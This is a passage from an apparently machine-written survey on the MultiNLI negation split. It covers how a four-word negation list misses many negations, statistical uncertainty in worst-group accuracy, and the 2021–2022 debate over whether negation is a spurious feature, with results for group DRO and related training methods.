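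| Ravuru and Srivastava | Standard training | BERT | Matched development set | None | None reported | 62.1% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | SCER | BERT | Matched development set | Training set | None reported | 73.9% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Standard training | RoBERTa | Matched development set | None | None reported | 71.3% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | SCER | RoBERTa | Matched development set | Training set | None reported | 77.0% |

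### How large a difference has to be

Worst-group accuracy is a percentage of a small number of pairs, so it would change if the test set contained different pairs of the same kind. For an accuracy a on n pairs, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). With an accuracy of 66%, it is:

- for the 886 marked entailments in the 2019 test set, √(0.66 × 0.34 / 886) = 0.016, or 1.6 points
- for its 1,148 marked neutral pairs, 1.4 points
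- for the 87 marked neutral pairs in the matched development set, √(0.66 × 0.34 / 87) = 0.051, or 5.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. A score of 66% on 886 pairs is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 63% and 69%. With 87 pairs, the range widens to about 56% to 76%.

Group DRO's 11.3-point advantage in 2019 is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points if the two errors are independent (√(1.6² + 1.4²)). Upweighting scored 1.6 points below standard training, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it failed to help, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm. PG-DRO's 1.4-point lead over group DRO could also be chance.

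These calculations somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because the models answer the same pairs and tend to get the same ones wrong. A better comparison counts the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are d such pairs out of n and the two models have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about √d / n. With 100 such pairs out of 886, it would be 1.1 points. This calculation requires the models' individual answers, which a table of accuracies does not provide.

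In the 2026 results with BERT, SCER's lead is about 10 of the 87 pairs over standard training and less than one pair per run over the weighted product of experts. With RoBERTa, SCER and both versions of the product of experts each averaged 67 correct pairs, or 77.0%. Ravuru and Srivastava averaged three runs per method, which reduces the variation from training, but every run used the same 87 pairs, so averaging does not reduce the error from having so few pairs.

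Differences in training also make scores vary. Published scores on the 2019 split are 77.7%, 77.5% and 73.5% for Group DRO, and 72.6% and 67.5% for Just Train Twice. The test pairs are the same in each case, so the gaps within each method come from how researchers trained and selected the models. Selection is noisy because half of the validation set contains only about 306 marked entailments, and at 70% accuracy the standard error on those is 2.6 points. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the best may therefore be choosing partly by luck.

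## 2020 to 2026: Negation that the four-word list misses

Every score on the negation split depends on a search for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis. The search misses "not", which is far more common than any of those four words, and it flags some hypotheses that don't negate anything. In 2019, the year the split appeared, He and colleagues illustrated the negation shortcut with a model that wrongly takes "I love dogs" to contradict "I don't love cats". If "I don't love cats" were the hypothesis, the split would count the pair as having no negation.

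### Negation in the unmarked groups

The MultiNLI paper by Williams and colleagues prints six randomly chosen development pairs, and three of the six hypotheses contain a negation. Only one of the three, "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all", includes a word on the four-word list, and only because "no one" is written with a separate "no". The list misses "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" and a sentence saying that money for housing was "still not enough".

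For linguists, negation includes more than separate words. The detector used in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022), for example, also searches for prefixes, suffixes and verbs with a negative meaning.

| Kind of negation | The list misses | The list marks |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | not, cannot, none, neither, nor, nowhere, without | no, never, nothing, nobody |
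| Contractions | didn't, isn't, won't | |
| Phrases | not at all | no one, no longer |
| Prefixes and suffixes | unhappy, impossible, careless | |
| Verbs and nouns | deny, avoid, refuse, lack | |

Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, give a rough idea of how common the negations missed by the list are. They used XNLI, whose English pairs came from the same procedure as MultiNLI's. The ten most frequent negations in the English pairs they kept occurred 989 times. "Not" accounted for 685 of these, and "no", "never", "nobody" and "no way" together for 268. The counts include premises and exclude sentences that were hard to rewrite without the negation.

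Negative prefixes and suffixes may be common too. In *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (Hossain and Blanco, 2022), they account for 30% of 153,273 negated sentences from translated texts, and single words account for 50%. But the collection includes only sentences that had a translation expressing the same meaning without negation, so the shares in ordinary text are probably different.

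There appears to be no published count of "not" or "n't" in MultiNLI's hypotheses, either in total or by label. The nearest figures count negation in both sentences or come from other data:

- Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran a trained negation detector on MultiNLI. Among the development pairs with a negation in either sentence, the most common label, presumably contradiction, covered 50%.
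- *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) counted SNLI pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in either sentence.
- Bruno and Roth (2022), in *LawngNLI*, searched the hypotheses of a training mix that combines MultiNLI with SNLI and other data. Their list adds "not", "n't", "none", "neither", "nor" and "cannot" to the four words. It matched 19.7% of contradictions, 7.4% of entailments and 6.9% of neutral hypotheses.

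| Data | Negation counted | Sentence | Contradictions among the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, 2019 split | Four-word list | Hypothesis | 76% |
| MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues | Parser tag | Either | 48% |
| MultiNLI, Hossain and colleagues | Trained detector | Either | 50% |
| SNLI | no, not, n't | Either | 58% |
| Training mix, Bruno and Roth | Ten cues | Hypothesis | 58%, if the labels are equally common |

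The word ranking by Gururangan and colleagues implies that at most about 60% of the occurrences of "not" in MultiNLI are in contradictions. Their fifth and last top word for contradiction is "none", which occurs in 0.1% of contradictions, or fewer than about 200. If all of its occurrences were in contradictions and smoothing added 100 to the count for each of the three labels, contradictions would account for at most 300 of 500, or 60%. "Not" ranks below "none" and is too common for smoothing to change its share much, so about the same limit applies to its actual occurrences.

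Adding "not" and "n't" to the list would move pairs from each unmarked group to the marked group with the same label. All three marked groups would grow, and contradictions would probably make up less than 76% of the marked pairs, though measuring the change would require a count. The parser tag gives a rough upper limit on the share of pairs that would be marked without being contradictions. It appears on 31% of development pairs, and 52% of those are not contradictions, so about 16% of all pairs contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 1.7% with the four-word list. Many of the 16% have the negation only in the premise, so the figure for hypotheses must be lower.

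### Marked hypotheses that deny nothing

The rule of Sagawa and colleagues checks whether one of four words is present, not what the word negates, so it marks all three of the following sentences. In "The guard who saw nothing called the police", the negation is in a subordinate clause, and the main claim is that the guard called. "The sign says 'No parking'" only quotes a negation. In "No, the trains run on Sundays", the "no" answers someone, and the rest of the sentence is positive.

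These four invented pairs show how the mark and the meaning can differ:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café is open every day. | The café isn't open on Mondays. | Contradiction | No |
| The mechanic fixed the car in two minutes. | The mechanic fixed the car in no time. | Entailment | Yes |
| All the runners finished the race. | Nobody failed to finish the race. | Entailment | Yes |
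| The shop never opens on Sundays. | The shop never opens on Sunday mornings. | Entailment | Yes |

The café hypothesis denies that the café is open on Mondays, but it contains no listed word, so the pair is grouped with the contradictions without negation. Changing "isn't open" to "is never open" would move it to the group with negation without changing the label. The mechanic did fix the car, and "no" is just part of a phrase meaning "quickly". In the race pair, "nobody" and "failed" cancel out, so the claim is positive. The shop hypothesis is negative, but it repeats a negation from the premise, and the rule does not use the premise.

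Such cases are fairly common in MultiNLI. Hossain and colleagues examined 100 pairs with a negation in at least one sentence, and the negation applied to the main predicate in only 62%. The negation matched one in the other sentence, as in the shop pair, in 26% of the entailments but only 2% of the contradictions.

Hartmann and colleagues found signs that a multilingual version of BERT predicts contradiction when only one of the two sentences contains a negation, a cue that the negation attribute misses. They removed negations that had no effect on the label and checked whether the model kept its correct answer. On contradictions, the model changed its answer more often in pairs left with no negation than in the full set, where some pairs still had one.

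Marking "in no time" is wrong only if the goal is to identify negative hypotheses. The mark is still correct for detecting reliance on the four words, because a model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction should misclassify the mechanic pair too.

### How often negation decides the label

Hossain and colleagues first compared how often negation appears in inference datasets and in ordinary English. In ordinary English, the share of sentences containing a negation ranged from 9% in Wikipedia to 30% across reviews, conversations, books and other texts. It was 22.6% in MultiNLI but 1.2% in SNLI, because photo captions rarely mention what is absent.

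They then counted a negation in their 100 MultiNLI pairs as important if removing it would change the label. By this test, 52% of the negations were unimportant. The share was 78% for entailment, 83% for neutral and 24% for contradiction. In one pair, the premise had an air conditioner running in summer and the hypothesis had it running in winter. Both sentences also contained "couldn't", but the seasons were enough to settle the label.

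If the marked pairs are similar, a model could do well on marked entailments and marked neutral pairs by ignoring the negation word. High accuracy on those groups would then show that the word does not mislead the model, but not that the model understands it. However, the percentages for each label come from only part of the 100 pairs, and most negations in the sample were words such as "not" and "n't" rather than the four on the list.

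To create pairs in which negation matters more, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs each from MultiNLI, SNLI and RTE (a collection from earlier inference competitions). They added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which gave three new pairs for each original and 4,500 in all. Two annotators labelled every new pair, and a third person settled disagreements. For example, the hypothesis "The lot had been vacant" followed from a premise about a vacant lot. Negating either sentence alone made the pair a contradiction, and negating both made it an entailment again.

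The table gives accuracy on the MultiNLI pairs for three language models trained on the original data.

| Pairs | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All development pairs | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 35.5% |
| Development pairs with negation | 88.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% | 50.2% |
| New, premise negated | 66.2% | 63.8% | 65.6% | 45.8% |
| New, hypothesis negated | 70.4% | 69.8% | 62.4% | 47.6% |
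| New, both negated | 63.6% | 65.4% | 63.6% | 47.0% |

The models did as well on existing pairs with negation as on the rest, but lost about 20 points on the new ones. Some of the original pairs came from the training data, so a model might have memorized the old label. Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because Hartmann and colleagues removed those originals before training their model and still found a large one.

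Their results also suggest that "not" works as a cue for contradiction. Among new pairs whose original version the model had classified correctly, it got about 85% right when adding "not" turned an entailment into a contradiction, but only about 34% right when adding "not" turned a contradiction into an entailment. The four-word list would not reveal this weakness, because an entailment with "not" in its hypothesis, if it has none of the four words, is grouped with the entailments without negation, the largest of the six groups.

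Hossain and colleagues also added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points for SNLI and RTE, but only by 3 to 6 points for MultiNLI. They took this as evidence that such models may be unable to learn negation in longer and more varied text. The difference could also come from the labels, which were less balanced in the new SNLI and RTE pairs. The most common label covered 79% of the pairs in RTE (where it was "no entailment"), 57% in SNLI and 39% in MultiNLI. Models could gain more in SNLI and RTE by learning which label was most common. The MultiNLI test had only 450 pairs, so the standard error of each score is about 2 points.

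### Negation of part of a sentence

Hossain and colleagues always negated the main verb, so their pairs do not cover phrases like "in no time". *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduced NaN-NLI, a test of sub-clausal negation, which applies to only part of a clause. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", the "not" applies only to the opening phrase, so she did feel betrayed.

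They took 48 premises from a chapter on negation in a reference grammar and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing the premise as little as possible. This gave 258 pairs: 117 contradictions, 97 entailments and 44 neutral pairs. For example, "He was here not ten minutes ago" entails that he was here less than ten minutes ago. Moving the "not" gives "He was not here less than ten minutes ago", which contradicts the premise.

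Truong and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested it on three sets of pairs. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Label | MultiNLI pairs with negation | New MultiNLI pairs by Hossain and colleagues | NaN-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 91.7 | 71.8 | 66.4 |
| Entailment | 83.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Neutral | 78.0 | 65.1 | 20.7 |
| All | 86.2 | 67.6 | 58.0 |

The model classified every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. Further training on Hossain and colleagues' pairs raised this to 14 premises and the overall F1 to 62.9. The retrained model got 56% of the pairs wrong when "not" applied to a quantity, as in "not one" or "not many", but none when it applied to one of two alternatives, as in "not on Friday but on Saturday". Some of these categories contain few pairs, so the rates are uncertain.

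On ordinary MultiNLI pairs with negation, the model did best on contradictions, as it would if it used negation as a cue. On NaN-NLI, most of its errors came from wrongly predicting entailment. Truong and colleagues attribute these errors to lexical overlap, since each hypothesis repeats most of its premise. Overlap can therefore outweigh negation when the two cues point to different labels.

The retrained model also did worse on negation words that have another grammatical role, such as "nothing", which can be a subject or an object. Its average F1 was 41 on hypotheses with these words and 60 on those with "not" and similar markers. "Nobody" and "nothing" are on the four-word list, so the marked groups may contain a higher proportion of these harder words than MultiNLI does overall. The test has too few pairs to show whether this affects worst-group accuracy.

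### Disputed labels in the small groups

Wrong labels limit the score even a perfect model can reach. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for marked entailments or marked neutral pairs. Williams and colleagues report that all five votes agreed for 58.2% of the pairs they checked, but they don't break this down by negation. One of the four later voters called the pair with "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" neutral, although its gold label is contradiction.

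Some evidence suggests that people disagree more about negated pairs. Bruno and Roth had two workers label each of 211 pairs with short premises from US court opinions. The workers agreed on 71% of the 107 pairs in which a negation was pivotal, and the reported figures imply about 81% agreement on the other 104. The difference is less than two standard errors, and it was smaller for long premises. Hossain and colleagues measured agreement on their new pairs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for the MultiNLI pairs, compared with 0.81 for SNLI and 0.85 for RTE. But all the new pairs contain an added negation, so the figures don't show whether negation itself caused the disagreement.

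Even if negation does not make labelling harder, the marked entailments are likely to contain a higher share of wrong labels than the unmarked ones, because there are so many marked contradictions. Suppose 2% of true contradictions were mislabelled as entailment, regardless of wording. The 2019 test set has 6,655 marked contradictions, so about 135 more would be among its 886 marked entailments, or 15% of them. Among the 40,496 unmarked entailments, about 700 would be mislabelled contradictions, or less than 2%. A perfect model would then score 85% on marked entailments and 98% on unmarked ones.

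If wrong labels alone explained a score of 66% on marked entailments, about 300 of the 886 labels would have to be wrong. The best published results make that unlikely. PG-DRO, which assigns pairs to groups by probability, scored 78.9% on its worst group, so it matched at least that share of the labels in every group. Unless it learned to reproduce the errors, at most about a fifth of the labels in any group can be wrong.

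## 2021 to 2022: The dispute over whether negation is a spurious feature

Researchers who use the negation split usually call the link between negation words and contradiction spurious. Sagawa and colleagues used that term for misleading rules of thumb that work for most training examples but not all. That definition does not settle how a model should treat a word like "never", which changes a sentence's meaning and so often changes the correct answer. Four papers from 2021 and 2022 disagree about this.

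### No single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the strictest position. They argued that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word occurs mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because the writer may have negated it or meant it sarcastically. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label:

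p(label | feature) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature and every label

They apply this to inference as well, and find it problematic that "cat", "sleeping" or even "not" strongly predicts the label. They accept that using "amazing" helps a system meant only to sort reviews accurately, but they object that data with such correlations cannot test whether a machine understands how words combine.

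They explain how the correlations arise by imagining a writer who draws examples from a collection in which the word appears equally often with each of two labels. When an example pairs the word with the first label, the writer discards it with probability r. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the second label is 1/(2 − r), which rises from 50% when r is 0 towards 100% as r approaches 1. Collecting more data from the same writer does not weaken the correlation, because the share depends only on r.

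With three labels, the same reasoning gives 1/(3 − 2r). In the negation split, 76.1% of the marked training hypotheses are contradictions, so r is about 0.84. The data therefore looks as if workers had started with a balanced set and thrown away 84% of the marked entailment and neutral pairs. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result is similar, not that people really write this way. They add that hiring more annotators helps only if their habits differ.

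Their test for an artifact is a z-statistic, which measures how far a word's share under one label is from the share expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under the label, and p₀ is the expected share, which is 1/3 with three labels. For the negation attribute and contradiction:

- p̂ = 11,158 / 14,671 = 0.7605
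- √(1/3 × 2/3 / 14,671) = 0.00389
- z = (0.7605 − 0.3333) / 0.00389 ≈ 110

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and used a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, to allow for the number of tests. The negation attribute's z is far above that. The comparison is slightly inexact because the attribute combines four words and counts hypotheses rather than occurrences.

The 2018 ranking by pointwise mutual information depended on p̂, with smoothing to lower the rank of rare words. The z-statistic takes frequency into account directly, so it also identifies common words that are only slightly associated with a label. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for neutral were "for" and "to". Such words seem to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the highest z for contradiction with the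 50 lowest. The model's probability of contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for the first set. They caution that a model may treat a word differently inside a real sentence.

A high z is evidence that a correlation exists, but it does not measure the correlation's strength. A word with 34% of its occurrences under one label would reach a z of 5 after about 125,000 occurrences. Even the absence of a listed word passes the test. Of the 191,504 unmarked training hypotheses, 35.2% are entailments, which gives a z of 17, although knowing that a hypothesis is unmarked barely reduces uncertainty about its label.

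Gardner and colleagues considered small edits to existing examples as a remedy. They proved, under strong assumptions, that editing removes the correlations if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits that always change the label can strengthen the correlations. He He, who had co-written the 2019 paper on residual fitting, gave an example in the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022). When crowd workers edited inference pairs to change their labels, the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%, apparently because the workers had again used negation to write contradictions.

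### An uninformative word can still matter

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein replied that Gardner and colleagues' criterion is easy to confuse with counterfactual invariance. Their criterion requires that a word on its own carry no information about the label, whereas counterfactual invariance requires that changing only that word leave the answer unchanged. Counterfactual invariance comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which Eisenstein co-wrote. Eisenstein used invented restaurant reviews, such as "The pizza was not too greasy", to show that neither property implies the other. In these reviews, the verb (with or without "not") and the description determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it.

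Suppose reviewers like pizza, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive. The word "pizza" is then informative about the sentiment label, but the label is invariant to the word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review.

The reverse case involves negation. Suppose that a collection contains these four kinds of review in equal numbers:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
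| The pizza was delicious. | Positive |
| The pizza was not disappointing. | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing. | Negative |
| The pizza was not delicious. | Negative |

In the collection, "not", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur equally often in positive and negative reviews. No single word predicts the sentiment, so the collection meets Gardner and colleagues' criterion. But adding or removing "not" reverses the sentiment of every review, so a model trained on this data still has to use the word.

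Such balance is also very unlikely in real text. If 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones contain "not", the word is uninformative, but 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. Negations and sentiment words are both uninformative only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Eisenstein therefore thought that Gardner and colleagues had attributed such correlations too narrowly to annotators' biases, when ordinary language also produces them.

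An experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this for inference. They added "not" to MultiNLI hypotheses, whatever the original label. Of the 500 pairs with a newly negated hypothesis, 47.6% were contradictions, 28.4% were neutral and 24.0% were entailments. The z for contradiction is 6.8, above the strict threshold, even though nobody had chosen "not" to fit a label. Crowd workers still wrote the original hypotheses, so some of the imbalance may reflect their habits. But the share of contradictions is far below the 76% in the negation split, which suggests that the meaning of negation accounts for part of the correlation and the workers' habits for much of the rest. The comparison is rough because the four listed words do not include "not".

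Eisenstein recommended removing correlations between the label and words that predict it but do not affect it, such as the correlation between "pizza" and praise. Negation does not qualify, because it can change the label. Eisenstein also noted that neither criterion, predicting the label or affecting it, gives a reason to treat "not" differently from "delicious", even though the discovery that negation predicts contradiction had done much to start this research. Deciding which correlations to worry about requires knowledge of the task.

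### The cost of balancing every word

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) objected to the practical consequences of Gardner and colleagues' view. Roy Schwartz had co-written the 2018 study of annotation artifacts with Noah Smith, among others. Smith also co-wrote *Competency Problems*, so the study's authors were divided on this.

Schwartz and Stanovsky found three meanings of "spurious correlation" in the literature: a correlation that exists for no good reason, such as the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI; a correlation that fails in new contexts; and any correlation between a single word and a label. They pointed out that the choice of definition matters for negation, because one could regard the link between "not" and contradiction as genuine.

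They then argued that balancing single words is not enough. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each complete text occurs equally often with every label, so a model can learn nothing from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky left open whether some intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

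Balancing just the negation attribute by deletion would mean keeping 1,521 marked hypotheses under each of the three labels and discarding the other 10,108 of the 14,671, or 69%. The correlations of "any", "because" and most other words with the labels would remain. The 2018 paper had already warned that deleting examples also removes valid ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing may remove useful knowledge. People rely on default assumptions when the context is incomplete. When asked who the US president is, for example, they assume the question is about the present. A model could not learn these defaults from a dataset with no such regularities.

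This argument is weaker for the negation cue. A default answer helps when information is missing, but in inference the model always has the premise. The 76% contradiction rate among marked hypotheses also mostly reflects one group of writers, and a model does not need it to understand "never". The model needs to learn how "never" changes a sentence, and Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend training data with more varied uses of negation for that purpose.

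Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest letting models decline to answer when they are unsure. That would help only a little on the negation split, since Jones and colleagues found that BERT was confident in many of its worst-group errors. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some harmful correlations, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default answer can cause harm. They therefore disagree with Gardner and colleagues mainly about whether removing all such correlations is a sensible goal.

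### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argued that researchers were calling two different kinds of feature spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is positive. Others, such as negation words, can be needed to determine the label. In the paper's example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". With "not" hidden, leaving "The differential will ___ grow", a reader cannot tell what the label should be.

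They describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity, or PN, applies to pairs that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else that fits the sentence replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency, or PS, applies to pairs that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

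If Y(X = x) is the label a pair would have if feature X were set to x, the definitions are:

PN = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = p( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Both depend on the rest of the pair, so a feature's overall PN and PS are averages over many pairs.

In the differential example, suppose that "surely", "also", "soon" and "never" are equally likely replacements for "not". The first three remove the contradiction and "never" keeps it, so the PN for this pair is 3/4. The PS is lower than 1 because adding "not" to a hypothesis doesn't always produce a contradiction. For the same premise, "The differential will grow" is an entailment, and adding "not" turns it into a contradiction. "The differential will worry investors" is neutral and stays neutral with "not". If these were the only two cases, the PS would be 1/2.

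Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the feature's probability of sufficiency. Negation is spurious by this definition because it does not guarantee a contradiction, though it is often necessary for one. They admit that the strict definition makes almost every feature in language spurious, since context can change the effect of nearly any word. They can therefore agree with Gardner and colleagues that "not" is spurious and still disagree about what a model should do. Joshi and colleagues hold that a model should respond to "not" and goes wrong only if it ignores the words that "not" combines with.

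Some contradictions contain negation but don't depend on it. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The woman was happy" and a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks "This will not work!" Her anger contradicts the premise even without the word "not".

In an appendix, they estimated PN from 20 randomly chosen examples, using a language model to replace the feature and labelling the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation. If all 20 examples contained negation, an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with a true value between about 0.58 and 0.92.

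In the MultiNLI pairs that Hossain and colleagues had checked by hand, negation was necessary for the label in a similar share of contradictions (76%), but seldom in pairs with the other two labels.

Their experiment with the added "not" also gives a rough range for PS, all of it well below 1. After the change, 47.6% of the 500 pairs were contradictions. Assuming a third of the pairs were contradictions originally, PS would be 21% if all of those stayed contradictions and 71% if none did.

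Joshi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of correlation between a word and a label, which can operate at the same time. The word's meaning can affect the label, and a common cause can produce both, such as a worker's habit of negating the premise to write a contradiction. The group counts in the negation split combine the two sources, so they cannot show how much of the 76% comes from each.

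### Experiments with overlap and exclamation marks

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues used lexical overlap as the necessary feature. For the irrelevant feature, they made a version of MultiNLI in which 25% of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those were labeled neutral. They reported the results for negation in appendices.

They first tested whether balanced data makes a model equally accurate with and without the feature. They made the labels equally common within each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. When the feature was "!!", accuracy was similar on both. When the feature was word overlap, a model trained on pairs whose hypotheses shared more than 80% of their words with the premise did poorly on pairs that shared less than 20%, especially entailments, even though overlap gave no information about the label in training.

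Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to the different knowledge the pairs require. An entailment with high overlap may depend on knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while one with low overlap may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold. The test is severe because the model never trains on low-overlap entailments. The comparison with "!!" is also uneven, since high- and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways, whereas adding "!!" changes nothing else about a pair.

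They next tried to erase each feature from the network's internal representation by repeatedly removing the directions from which a simple classifier could detect it. Erasing overlap sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, while erasing "!!" had little effect. When they erased negation, accuracy on the inference task stayed much higher than it had for overlap, but eventually dropped suddenly. This result supports the same conclusion as the overlap result, but less clearly.

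The third experiment measured how easily a classifier could detect the feature in the network's representation after different kinds of training. The measure, called compression, is higher when the representation makes it easier to describe which pairs have the feature.

| Training method | Negation | Lexical overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the data | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
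| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Debiased focal loss gives less weight to pairs that are easy for a bias model. None of the methods made negation harder to detect. With group DRO, the classifier's accuracy at detecting it rose from 86.7% to 89.8%. These changes are small, but they are no evidence that group DRO works by removing a network's information about whether a negation word is present.

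The contrast with "!!" is less consistent than Joshi and colleagues suggest. Subsampling and group DRO made the exclamation marks much harder to detect, but the other two methods had little effect. The contrast was clearer in a separate experiment on artificial sequences. A symbol that reversed the correct label, as negation can, stayed easy to detect however weakly it correlated with the label, while an irrelevant symbol became harder to detect as the correlation weakened.

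### What the six groups can test

A model can be equally accurate on all six groups and still use negation. A model that labelled every pair correctly would score 100% on each group. It would also predict "contradiction" for 76% of marked training hypotheses and 30% of unmarked ones, so its predictions would have the same z of 110 as the labels. Replacing "never" with "always" would often change its prediction, as it should.

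A model that ignored negation would do badly. Suppose it cannot detect negation words but otherwise makes no mistakes, so it gives each pair the label that would be correct without the negation. The table shows its accuracy, estimated from Hossain and colleagues' percentages, alongside that of two other imaginary models. The last column uses the group sizes in the 2019 test set.

| Model | Marked contradictions | Marked entailments | Marked neutral pairs | All marked pairs |
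|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "contradiction" to every marked pair | 100% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Ignores the negation | 24% | 78% | 83% | 37% |
| Interprets the negation correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages come from only 100 pairs, which had many kinds of negation in either sentence, so they apply only roughly to the four listed words. Still, the model that ignores negation would probably have a worst-group accuracy well below BERT's 66%, and its worst group would be marked contradictions. Worst-group accuracy therefore penalises a model for ignoring negation as well as for relying on it too much.

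It is harder to tell from the score why a model failed. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on another robust-training method, prints example pairs from the split. In the entailment example with negation, the premise puts the total cost of the postal service in 1988 at about $36, and the hypothesis is that it cost citizens "almost nothing". A model that gets this wrong might associate "nothing" with contradiction, or it might fail to infer that $36 is almost nothing. The contradiction example classified as having no negation includes residents who "can't go anywhere else", so a model may need to interpret negation in the no-negation groups too.

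Joshi and colleagues found the same problem with word overlap. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from MultiNLI. High overlap is a misleading cue in both sets, but HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. Similarly, entailments with negation words may be difficult partly because of how those words combine with others.

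Schwartz and Stanovsky listed several meanings of "spurious", and the split best supports the one about correlations that fail in new contexts. How often negation accompanies contradiction depends on who wrote the sentences and how, and Eisenstein argues that such frequencies change more readily from one collection to another than the meanings of words do. The split cannot support the view that negation is irrelevant to the label, because negation is relevant in most contradictions that contain it. It also does not test whether a model's answers are independent of every single word, since even a perfect model would fail that test.

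Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model withstands that kind of change, as long as the pairs within each group stay the same kind. A model could score much lower than on its worst group in the split if, for example, most negated entailments in a new collection were double negatives.

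## 2021 to 2026: The other cues in the same data

Negation is one of many cues in MultiNLI. The classifiers of 2018 also used sentence length and words such as "because", and BERT and its successors also use lexical overlap. A model with a high worst-group score on the negation split may therefore be more robust in general, or it may only be less easily misled by the four negation words. The evidence since 2021 is mixed, but the most direct comparison showed no benefit beyond negation.

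### The same models on negation and on overlap

In *AGRO*, Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) trained DeBERTa, a newer language model than BERT, on the 2019 training set. They measured its accuracy separately on pairs where negation points to the wrong label and on pairs where high lexical overlap does. They counted overlap as high when more than 90% of the hypothesis's distinct words also occur in the premise.

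| Training method | All pairs | Negation misleads | Overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| Group DRO with negation groups | 84.8% | 84.2% | 43.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.6% | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| AGRO | 85.3% | 82.3% | 51.8% |

Group DRO gained 8.4 points on the negation pairs and lost 2.4 on the overlap pairs. With RoBERTa, it gained 4.3 points and lost 5.2. The model that did best on negation still got more than half of the overlap pairs wrong. The negation split does not show this because it spreads those pairs across its large groups.

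The exact levels are less certain than the contrast. Joshi and colleagues had measured 93.6% for RoBERTa-large on high-overlap MultiNLI pairs that were not entailments, about twice the figures here, so the score depends heavily on the model and on how one defines the set. Paranjape and colleagues do not report how many overlap pairs they used. Their appendix lists 84.8% on the negation pairs for a DeBERTa model with nearly the same standard training. This is either a misprint or a sign that the 75.8% is too low. The RoBERTa results do not have this discrepancy and show a contrast in the same direction.

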